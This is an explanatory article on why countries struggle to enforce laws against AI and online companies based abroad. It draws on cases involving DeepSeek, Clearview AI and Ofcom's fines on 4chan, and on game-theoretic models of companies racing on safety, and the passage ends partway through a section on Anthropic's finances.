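# Binding AI companies whose services are hosted outside a country's jurisdiction

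## What it means for an AI service to be beyond a country's reach

Most people who use AI models do so through an internet service. They type a question into a website or app, and a model running in a data centre generates a reply. An AI platform includes the model, the website, app or programming interface that gives access to it, and the company and computers behind it. The provider is the company that develops the model and offers it to others.

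No part of an AI service has to be located in the country where the user lives. Offshore hosting means running a platform from a place where the user's country cannot directly enforce its law. Some companies choose such a place because its law is less demanding, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Others start at home and pick up users abroad. Either way, the user's country may have a law that covers the service but no means of applying it. The enforcement gap is the difference between the conduct a law covers and the conduct the country's authorities can punish or stop.

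In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days of its launch, to limit their processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect. According to Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the authority's press notice, the companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The notice's headline used the word "blocks". Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, considered this an overstatement, because the app had been removed from the stores but people who had already installed it could still use it, and the website still worked. The Garante had written to an association of Italian internet providers about the offence, but it could not require them to block the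 site because Italy's blocking laws covered pirated content and illegal betting, not breaches of privacy.

So the order had some effect on the app and none on the website. To see why, it helps to take a platform apart.

### The layers of an AI platform

Users reach an AI service through a website or an app, which usually comes from an app store. The website has a domain name, an address that a registry keeps on file and that computers look up to find the right machine. If the service costs money, payments typically go through a card network and a firm that processes the charges. The provider is a legal person with a registered home, contracts and a bank account. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute (chips and data centres) can run the model. The provider may own or rent the chips and the data centre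 that houses them. Its owners and staff live somewhere, travel, and can be imprisoned.

Each layer of an AI service can belong to a different company in a different country. According to the Italian Competition Authority (2026), the Turkish service NOVA AI provides a single interface to several chatbots and does not aggregate or process their responses. An order to its Turkish owner could change what NOVA's users see but would not change the underlying chatbots.

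The separation between a service's operator and its host can also help a regulator. Telecompaper's *OVHcloud ordered to block pirated content in French court challenge* reports that a Paris court ordered OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to block two pirate film sites that ran on its infrastructure. Because the order applied to the host, it did not depend on anyone catching the people who operated the sites.

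### The powers to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three different powers of a state. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, takes its definitions from a standard restatement of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the ability to make a country's law applicable to people, conduct or interests. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the ability to subject people or things to the process of its courts or tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the ability to compel compliance or punish its absence. (Some writers manage with two: van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues (2024), in *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, divide adjudication between the making of rules and their application.)

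A state's power to prescribe law extends well beyond its borders. Under Section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state may make law for its own nationals wherever they are, and for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy*, an article from the early years of the web, cites a US Supreme Court ruling that applied American competition law to London reinsurers because their conduct in London, though legal in England, had substantial effects in the United States. The EU's data protection regulation similarly covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. DeepSeek's reply to the Garante looks wrong under that test, and Longo calls it wrong. Even with the better legal argument, the Garante did not get the website blocked.

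A state can normally enforce its laws only within its own territory. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which Turkey had put a French officer on trial after a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no general ban on applying a country's laws and courts to acts abroad, but it held that, without a rule permitting it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". That limit on enforcement still stands. The freedom to apply laws to acts abroad has since narrowed, as van Benthem and colleagues explain, and a state that legislates for foreigners abroad now has to show some link between itself and the conduct.

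Italy can pass a law that covers a company in Singapore because the law itself changes nothing in Singapore. But an Italian officer who seizes a server there is doing the work of Singapore's police, which only Singapore can permit. It can do so case by case or in advance, by treaty. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for example, one member country may obtain data stored in another if the person entitled to disclose it agrees. Ordinary treaty requests for evidence are slow, though, and van Benthem and colleagues note that investigators who want data from abroad more often go to an intermediary in their own country that controls the data.

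Goldsmith points out that Tobago can pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, but the law's real scope depends on Tobago's ability to enforce it. In general, a country can enforce its laws only against people who are present or have assets on its territory, people against whom foreign courts will enforce that country's judgments, and people it can extradite.

### One request, traced

Suppose a subscriber in Milan pays monthly for a chatbot run by a company in Singapore. The company rents servers in Malaysia, and a firm in London processes its payments. The chatbot's web address ends in .com, a domain whose registry is in the United States.

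When the subscriber types a question, her computer looks up the .com address, and her Italian internet provider carries the request to the data centre in Malaysia. A copy of the model's weights runs there on rented chips and produces an answer, which travels back the same way. At the end of the month, the London firm charges her Italian bank card and passes the money to Singapore. Italy can plausibly make law for all of this, since the service affects a person in Milan, but its power to compel compliance is much less consistent across these steps.

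| Layer | Where it is | Who can compel it | What an order could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and internet provider | Italy | Italy | Block the website for most Italian users, if a statute allows such orders |
| App store | A company with business in Italy | Italy, and the store's home country | Remove the app; installed copies may keep working |
| Domain name | United States | United States | Switch off the address everywhere, until the provider registers another |
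| Payment channel | London, and the user's bank in Italy | The UK for the processor, Italy for the bank | Stop the subscription; a free version could continue |
| Provider | Singapore | Singapore | Change the model, the service or the company's records |
| Weights, chips and data centre | Malaysia | Malaysia for the machines, Singapore through the provider | Shut down this copy of the model |
| Owners and staff | Singapore, and wherever they travel | Singapore, and any country they enter or keep money in | Fine or arrest individuals |

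Only an order to the provider could change how the model behaves, and that order has to come from Singapore. An Italian court could give judgment against the company in its absence and ask a Singaporean court to enforce it. But, as Goldsmith points out, countries have no general obligation to enforce each other's judgments, and they often refuse when a judgment conflicts with local policy. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, which is unlikely if Singapore never adopted Italy's rule.

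Italy does have the measures at the top of the table. Goldsmith argues, against people who thought the internet ungovernable, that a state can regulate a foreign source indirectly, through the people and property on its own territory: local users, internet providers, and the hardware and software that receive the transmission. He accepts that some people will get around these measures, but argues that they need only make evasion hard enough to achieve acceptable control. That seems right for a rule meant to keep most residents off a service. The argument is much weaker for a rule about how a company trains or tests its model, because blocking the website in Italy doesn't change the model.

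### Why the company matters more than the server

The Malaysian data centre is one of the easier parts of the platform to replace. If Malaysia closes it, the provider can copy the weights to rented machines in another country and keep operating, though the move will take longer if it needs thousands of advanced chips. If Singapore orders the company's directors to change the service, the order binds them wherever the servers are. And if the provider opened a Milan office with staff and a bank account, Italy would have someone to compel even if all the chips stayed in Malaysia.

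A dispute in Canada shows how far a local office can expose a company to a country's laws. In April 2024, a Canadian production order (an order to hand over records) directed OVHcloud's French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to produce account data linked to servers outside Canada. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who handles such demands for companies, places the data in France, the UK and Australia, and explains that obeying would break a French law designed to protect French control of data. heise online's *Canadian Court* also describes a conflict between the Canadian court's order and French criminal law. In July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply and obstructing justice.

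OVHcloud is contesting the charges. According to CyberInsider, it argues that each national subsidiary is a separate legal entity under the law of the country where the data sits, and that Canada should have made a treaty request, which French authorities said they could process within weeks. A court may accept this defence, but Canada could prosecute effectively because OVHcloud has a company and two data centres there. Without them, a treaty request would have been almost the only option.

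Storing data in Europe does not put Microsoft's American parent company beyond the reach of American courts. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that Anton Carniaux, general counsel of Microsoft France, told the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that data from French public bodies would never go to the US government.

Server location still matters because the country where the servers are can seize them, and its law can conflict with a foreign order, as French law does in the OVHcloud case. But a regulator that wants to change a company's conduct should consider whom it can compel before it considers where the servers are.

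### From the easiest company to bind to the hardest

A foreign company is easiest to bind when it has staff, an office or money in the country. The authority can then serve papers on it, fine it and, if it refuses to pay, take its property. Longo observes that the big American technology firms, which have European bases and do a lot of business there, tend to comply with EU privacy law, though slowly.

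A company with customers but no assets in the country is harder to bind. The authority cannot seize anything, but it can threaten the company's future sales there. It may also require the company to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the jurisdiction who deals with the authorities. In July 2026 Italy fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for several breaches of data protection law. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, one breach was its delay in naming an EU representative. A representative gives the authority an address to write to, but does not by itself give it anything to seize.

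Some companies affect a country's residents but have no customers or assets there, so the country cannot pressure them by threatening to shut them out of its market. The best-known example is Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web.

If the operator is anonymous, the authority does not know whom to name in its order. It has to work through the host, the registry or the payment firm, and hope that one of them is in a cooperative country.

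Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the provider has published, raise a different difficulty. DeepSeek has published weights, so even if the Chinese companies complied fully, copies would keep running on other people's machines. Many of these copies may be hosted by local businesses that a court could reach, but enforcement is difficult because there are so many hosts and new ones can appear at any time.

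The last case is a facility on no state's territory, such as a data centre on a satellite or on a ship in international waters. There is no host state to send in the police, but the ship flies some country's flag, and its owners have nationalities and bank accounts. If those accounts are in Milan, the owners are near the easy end of the scale, wherever the ship is.

### What makes a constraint binding

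A binding constraint is a limit on a company's conduct that someone else can enforce, with consequences the company cannot avoid by changing its mind. A limit's legal form alone does not determine whether it is binding.

A law has the great advantage of applying without the company's agreement, but the state can enforce it only where it can reach something the company values. A licence condition is a term that a company accepts in return for permission to do something. The authority can enforce it by withdrawing the permission, so it needs no foreign court and no assets to seize, provided the company still wants the permission. A contract binds the parties who signed it. A cloud company, for instance, can cut off a customer that breaks its terms, but the two can also agree to change those terms, and the public usually has no say. A company that breaks a public promise loses some reputation,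 but it can choose to accept that loss unless a law or contract attaches a penalty.

A company's promises can also become binding. In December 2025, less than a year after DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, the same two companies settled a case with Italy's competition authority, which had objected that users got too little warning about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. According to *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, published by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek agreed that within 90 days it would display a permanent warning in Italian, add another for legal, medical and financial questions, translate its terms and conditions, and work on reducing hallucinations. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) notes that such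 commitments become mandatory once the authority accepts them, and that the authority imposed no fines. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes a 120-day window before fines become possible.

DeepSeek is now legally bound by the settlement, but the settlement doesn't establish whether Italy could collect a fine from two companies in Hangzhou and Beijing. A warning banner and a translation cost little, so DeepSeek's willingness to supply them is weak evidence of what it would do if Italy demanded something expensive, such as withholding a model.

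## Where enforcement fails between a law and a paid fine

By October 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 companies under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires online services to protect UK users from illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Two companies had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined. Griffiths (2026) reports these figures in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, and explains that most of the fines are unpaid because Ofcom began mostly with small, risky services, the vast majority of which are overseas.

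An authority has to get through seven steps before a foreign company pays a fine. The law must cover the conduct. The authority must detect it, serve notice on the company, obtain evidence and win a decision that survives appeal. If the company has no local assets, a foreign court must recognise the decision. The authority must then find money to collect. Failure at any step is enough to leave the fine unpaid. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, about one case in five would end in a paid fine. An authority that can't collect may still get the company to stop the conduct, which is often what the authority wanted.

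### Scope, detection and notice

A country has most control over the first step, since its parliament can rewrite the law, but new AI products can still be used in ways legislators didn't foresee. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children and share them on Musk's social network, X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of such images spreading there.

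That investigation covered the social network, not the image generator. Emma Wright, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that the Act does not specifically mention AI products. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons media committee, doubted whether it covered a model's ability to undress someone in a photograph. The Act might not have applied at all to a similar tool with no social network attached, wherever its servers were. According to Fortune (2026), the government said it was bringing into force a law against supplying such tools.

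Regulators can detect a breach more easily when outsiders can see it. Anyone could see Grok's images on X. Even so, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until it investigated. A breach inside the company, such as a skipped safety test or a forbidden source of training data, is much harder to notice. Inspectors with the right powers can enter an office in their own country but not one abroad.

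A company that intends to refuse to comply has good reason to dispute how it was served, because a defect in service can undo the steps that follow. 4chan, an American message board, told Ofcom that its notices had not been properly served. Griffiths writes that some companies have deliberately incorporated in places where the corporate register reveals little, so Ofcom struggles to identify anyone it can serve.

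### Evidence held by a foreign company

The UK has made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of people without their consent. To prosecute someone, the police need to know who typed the request, and for Grok, X and xAI hold that information. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that British police failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases, including one involving Jess Davies. Some suspects were anonymous, and some appeared to be overseas. Victims said X had not answered police requests for information, but their account doesn't establish how many requests the police made or why X did not answer.

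American investigators have had more success. Court Watch reports that the FBI used a search warrant to get from X the prompts that a man had allegedly given Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. X is an American company, so it had to comply with the warrant. A British force that wants the same records has to rely on X to cooperate voluntarily, or ask for help through an agreement with the United States.

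Regulators can treat a failure to provide information as an offence, and this seems to work for companies with a large local business. Meta, X and TikTok went to court in the UK to resist Ofcom's demands for data on their content moderation, and lost, as Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports. If a company has nothing in the UK, a fine for withholding information is as hard to collect as any other. Ofcom's first fine against 4chan, in October 2025, was £20,000 for failing to provide information, plus daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000.

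### Clearview AI

The facial recognition company Clearview AI has tested nearly every step between a law and a paid fine. It turns each face it finds online into a set of numbers and sells searches of its database to police forces and other state agencies. In 2021 the British campaign group Privacy International and others complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* reports that the regulators all found Clearview's conduct illegal. Five European countries fined the company.

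| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's EU fines alone come to almost €96 million. Austria's regulator also found that the company had broken the law, but did not fine it. Privacy International writes that Clearview has "rejected, ignored or evaded" the fines, though the group is not neutral and has since intervened against the company in the British courts.

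The British case has gone furthest in the courts. Along with the fine, the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of UK residents and delete the ones it had. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled in its favour. 11KBW, a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case, summarises the reasoning in *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. The tribunal found that Clearview's activities were within the law's territorial scope, which concerns where a company is and whose data it handles, but outside its material scope, which concerns the kind of activity. The Commissioner therefore had no power to act. Clearview had argued that it served foreign law enforcement and national security agencies.

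The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the Commissioner won on three of four grounds. Clearview had argued that its work had effectively merged with its clients' state functions. The tribunal found that Clearview and its clients were no more merged than the parties to any deal that involves sending electronic data. Clearview had also argued that it gathered data passively and did not monitor anyone. The tribunal held that a company can be monitoring people even if nobody looks at the output, as long as it gathered the data so that someone can look when needed.

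The Commissioner clearly won on scope, but the ruling produced no payment. The tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine was justified. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal on scope, which determines whether the Commissioner had the power to impose the fine, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. No judgment had been reported by early December, more than four years after the penalty. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal can consider the fine itself.

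The Dutch regulator had a much shorter route to a final decision. Clearview did not file an objection, so it lost the right to appeal. It said that it had no office or customers in the EU, that EU law did not apply to it, and that the fine was unenforceable. Clearview is probably wrong that EU law does not apply, given how the Upper Tribunal interpreted nearly identical rules. But it has been right so far about enforcement, because even with a final decision, the regulator has nothing in the Netherlands to seize.

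Clearview has been more vulnerable at home. In May 2022, the same month as the UK fine, it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. A separate group of American claimants negotiated a settlement that would have given them a stake in the company's future value instead of cash. A federal appeals court has since thrown that deal out, partly because it found the benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Jurisdiction over a defendant doesn't guarantee payment, but the Illinois settlement did change what Clearview sells, which none of the European fines seems to have done.

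In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's managers as well as the company, under an Austrian law that makes some data protection breaches criminal. Keeping the company's money in New York wouldn't protect the managers from prison. But a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, and the United States may well refuse to extradite anyone. The managers can probably avoid the risk by staying out of Europe, which may be only an inconvenience.

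### Why courts don't collect another country's fines

Courts often enforce foreign judgments between private parties, but the Dutch regulator can't expect the same for its fine against Clearview, which is based in New York. If Clearview had rented an office in Amsterdam and left without paying, its landlord could have sued in a Dutch court and taken the judgment to New York with a good chance of getting the money.

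Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule for the US Supreme Court in 1825, writing that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Court distinguished penal laws, which punish an offence against the public, from laws that give a remedy to the person harmed. A fine payable to a government looks penal on that test, even if the statute calls it administrative. English courts also refuse to collect foreign taxes and penalties.

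One reason for the rule is that a court collecting a foreign state's fine exercises that state's power inside the court's own country. The *Lotus* judgment said a state may not exercise its power in another's territory without permission. Judges also don't want to evaluate other governments' policies. A New York court that collected Dutch privacy fines would have to give a public reason for refusing Russian fines for criticising the army, so refusing all foreign fines is simpler. States can agree to collect each other's fines, as EU members have for some of theirs, but without such an agreement a regulator has no right to another state's help.

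Members of the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention agree to recognise each other's court judgments, but the Convention does not give regulators a way to enforce fines abroad. It covers only "civil or commercial matters" and expressly excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters. A regulator can ask its own courts to turn an unpaid fine into a judgment debt, as Ofcom does, but the Convention probably doesn't cover that debt either, because it is still a government's claim for a penalty. The Convention has been in force for most of the EU since September 2023 and for the UK since July 2025. The United States had signed but not ratified it when the UK joined.

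A private lawsuit avoids the rule against penal judgments, since damages go to the victim. In June 2026 Jess Asato, a British MP, sued xAI in the High Court in London after people used Grok to make sexualised images of her. Computer Weekly reports that she is claiming damages for breach of data protection law and misuse of private information. If she wins and xAI refuses to pay, she could ask an American court to enforce the award. The Convention wouldn't help her, because it also excludes privacy and defamation, so the court would apply its own rules on foreign judgments.

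### 4chan against Ofcom

So far the home state has merely declined to help. 4chan tried to get an American court to stop the foreign regulator altogether.

Ofcom decided that the Online Safety Act applied to 4chan because the site claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, about 7% of them in the UK, and used those figures to attract advertisers. Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content, but 4chan did not provide one. In August 2025, 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington. Both said they had no operations or infrastructure outside the United States and that Ofcom was violating their constitutional right to free speech.

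Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom counts as part of the British state under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the American statute on lawsuits against foreign governments, and is therefore immune. He rejected the companies' argument that an exception for commercial activity applied, because Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses don't do. He wrote that the companies were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to excerpts of the opinion in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). No appeal had been reported by early December.

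Ofcom won the case but came no closer to collecting its fines. By then it had fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for lacking age checks. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether an American court could enforce the penalties. The judge did observe that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and cited a 1995 case in which a court had refused to enforce a British judgment for that reason. He added that they need not enforce foreign penal judgments even when there is no constitutional problem. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

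Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts get in the way, there comes a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats this as surrender and wants Congress to go further. Two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity in cases like this one, so that American companies could sue them in US courts. Neither was law when he wrote. If either passes, just sending a notice to an American company could get a foreign regulator sued, and small regulators might well decide not to send one.

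### Unpaid fines and changed conduct

Ofcom can collect a fine fairly easily when a company has British assets, by getting a judgment debt from a UK court and sending bailiffs. When a company has none, Griffiths writes, Ofcom often has to hire private specialists and work with foreign law enforcement to find people and property to pursue. He expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. That is plausible, but Ofcom has mostly fined small firms, so it has little evidence yet.

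The Act has been more effective than the unpaid fines make it look. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, and the site introduced age checks. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that four of the fined sites had blocked visitors from the UK and three were running unchanged. Even Byrne says that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He has an interest in making those four look brave, and a company that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily complied. Still, many companies with no British assets seem to respond to Ofcom before anyone tries to collect from them.

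Ofcom, the UK regulator, can ask a court for business disruption measures, which order firms such as payment companies and internet providers to stop serving a site. But it can't get them just because a company hasn't paid a fine. If the site has blocked British visitors or added age checks, it is no longer in breach, and Ofcom has no good way to collect the fine. Griffiths proposes letting Ofcom seek these orders for non-payment alone, and also against sites that could easily unblock the UK later.

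### The case against fining foreign companies

Byrne thinks Ofcom ought to fail. He argues that the UK may block 4chan for its own residents, which 4chan accepts it might do, but that an American company publishing in America has a constitutional right not to help. On this view, each country controls what comes in at its own border and leaves foreign publishers alone. If Britain can fine an American forum for what British readers find there, so can governments with much less respect for speech. Privacy International, which supports cross-border enforcement, concedes that governments often regulate badly, citing the UK's secret orders to make Apple weaken its encryption.

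The principle fits 4chan less neatly than Byrne suggests. 4chan used its British audience to sell advertising, and most of the money Ofcom wants is for missing age checks, not for any opinion that 4chan published. Age checks deter some adults from reading lawful material, so some of the speech concern remains. But a company that earns money from a country's residents has a weak claim to ignore all of that country's rules.

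A website is visible almost everywhere, so its owner could in theory have to obey nearly 200 legal systems, some of which contradict each other. In practice, as Goldsmith's Tobago example suggests, a small company with everything in one country mostly has to worry about that country's laws. But if governments close the enforcement gap, small companies will face the conflicting laws that multinationals already face, without the legal departments to handle them.

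A forum can avoid a country's rules by blocking users there, though those users lose access. Clearview can't do the same, because the dispute is about the people in its photographs, not its customers. To obey the Commissioner, it would have to work out which faces belong to UK residents. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the Court of Appeal an order to delete data could end its business. That may be exaggerated, and it's hard to sympathize with a company that copied people's faces without asking. But developers of AI models trained on the public web could make the same complaint, because it's hard to remove one country's residents from a dataset with no record of where people lived.

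Free speech is a weaker objection to rules that require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities or report a serious accident. A foreign regulator that fined an American company for breaking such a rule would still struggle to collect, because American courts can refuse to enforce a foreign penalty whether or not it concerns speech. Fines under the EU AI Act would be similarly hard to collect if the provider has no assets in Europe.

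## Why companies resist limits, and when they ask for them

Clearview AI resisted every European regulator that fined it, while DeepSeek agreed to show its Italian users a warning banner. What each company stood to lose explains much of the difference. A company that receives an order from a foreign regulator can obey it, ignore it or leave the country's market, and a reasonable first guess is that it will choose whichever harms its business least.

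### What one company has to lose

On that assumption, a company complies if:

cost of compliance < (chance of paying the fine × fine) + (chance of losing the market × profit there)

A hypothetical provider would have to spend €12 million to obey a country's rule. The fine for refusing is €30 million, and the provider makes €60 million in profit there.

| Chance of paying the fine | Chance of losing the market | Expected cost of refusing | What the provider does |
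|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | €27 million | Complies |
| 5% | 0% | €1.5 million | Refuses |
| 5% | 25% | €16.5 million | Complies |

If the only threat is the fine, the regulator needs a better than 40% chance of collecting it to make compliance worthwhile for the company. At a 5% chance, the fine would have to exceed €240 million. A parliament that responds to unpaid fines by raising the maximum therefore adds little deterrence if the chance of collection stays close to zero. But if the regulator can also credibly threaten exclusion, a 17.5% chance of losing the market is enough to make compliance worthwhile, and exclusion doesn't depend on a foreign court.

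This fits the cases so far fairly well. Clearview said it had no EU customers to lose, and DeepSeek had an easy way to keep its Italian users.

The formula leaves out some considerations. Managers may care about being able to travel, and 4chan's owners seem to care about free speech. A company may also expect that if it gives in to one regulator, fifty others will make the same demand, which gives it more reason to resist the first. It has more reason to comply when one change to a product satisfies many countries at once.

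If obeying cost our provider €70 million, it would do better to leave a market worth only €60 million. Some AI companies have taken the milder step of releasing models late in Europe. Companies can also try to change the rule. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) treats them as strategic players that sometimes try to capture the regulatory framework, while governments use regulation to promote their own national interests.

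### Two companies in a race

A rule that slows a company down also puts it at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't have to follow the rule. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to hold back and test their models thoroughly before release, or to race. The numbers below are hypothetical payoffs, with the first company's listed first.

| | Second company holds back | Second company races |
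|---|---|---|
| **First company holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second company holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is better either way. The second company faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

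Now suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 on racing and can enforce it against both companies. A company that races gets 2 if the other holds back and −1 if the other races, while a company that holds back still gets 3 and 0 respectively. Both companies therefore hold back and get 3, so both are better off because of a penalty that neither incurs. The penalty works as long as it is above 1 after allowing for the chance of escaping it. If the government could enforce it only 40% of the time, the expected penalty would be 0.8, and both companies would race.

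If the penalty reaches only the domestic company, the foreign company still races. The domestic company gets 0 if it holds back and −1 if it races, so it holds back, while its rival gets 4. If it moves abroad, it escapes the penalty, both companies race, and it gets 1. It therefore gains by moving as long as moving reduces its payoff by less than 1. The country then faces the same race it would have faced without the law, and it has lost the company.

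If the law also bound its foreign rival, the domestic company's payoff would rise from 0 to 3, which gives it a commercial reason to ask for regulation. The foreign company has the opposite interest, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3.

The game assumes the companies meet only once. If they met repeatedly and each could see what the other was doing, each could hold back for as long as the other did. But AI companies can't easily see each other's training runs. The game also assumes winning the race is worth more than restraint. If racing is dangerous enough to the company doing it, the payoff for winning might fall from 4 to below 3, and two companies that trusted each other could hold back without any law.

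### A model of racing with a risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds that danger to the model. In this version, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

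A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, is 0 when a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skimping on precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so its expected gain from the cut is *εse*/*μ*. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the chance of a disaster, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which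 happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
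| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In all of these examples, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. If skill matters much more than in these examples and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind.

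When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

Despite all this risk-taking, the most capable team finishes first in each version, just as it would if every team took full precautions. A rule that imposed the same high safety level on every team would therefore leave every team's place unchanged. But if the rule didn't cover one team, that team could overtake more capable rivals by being less careful.

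The model is much simpler than the AI industry. It has one winner, equal enmity between all the teams and no customers, and precautions always slow a team down. In reality, several companies sell competing AI systems, second place can be worth billions, and some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. These differences probably make the real race less reckless than the one in the model. But a company that expects its AI to build the next, better AI may think being first is worth nearly everything, and in that case the model is closer to reality.

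### Commercial pressure on a leading company

Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% growth the quarter before. An operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because the company had bought expensive computing power on short contracts.

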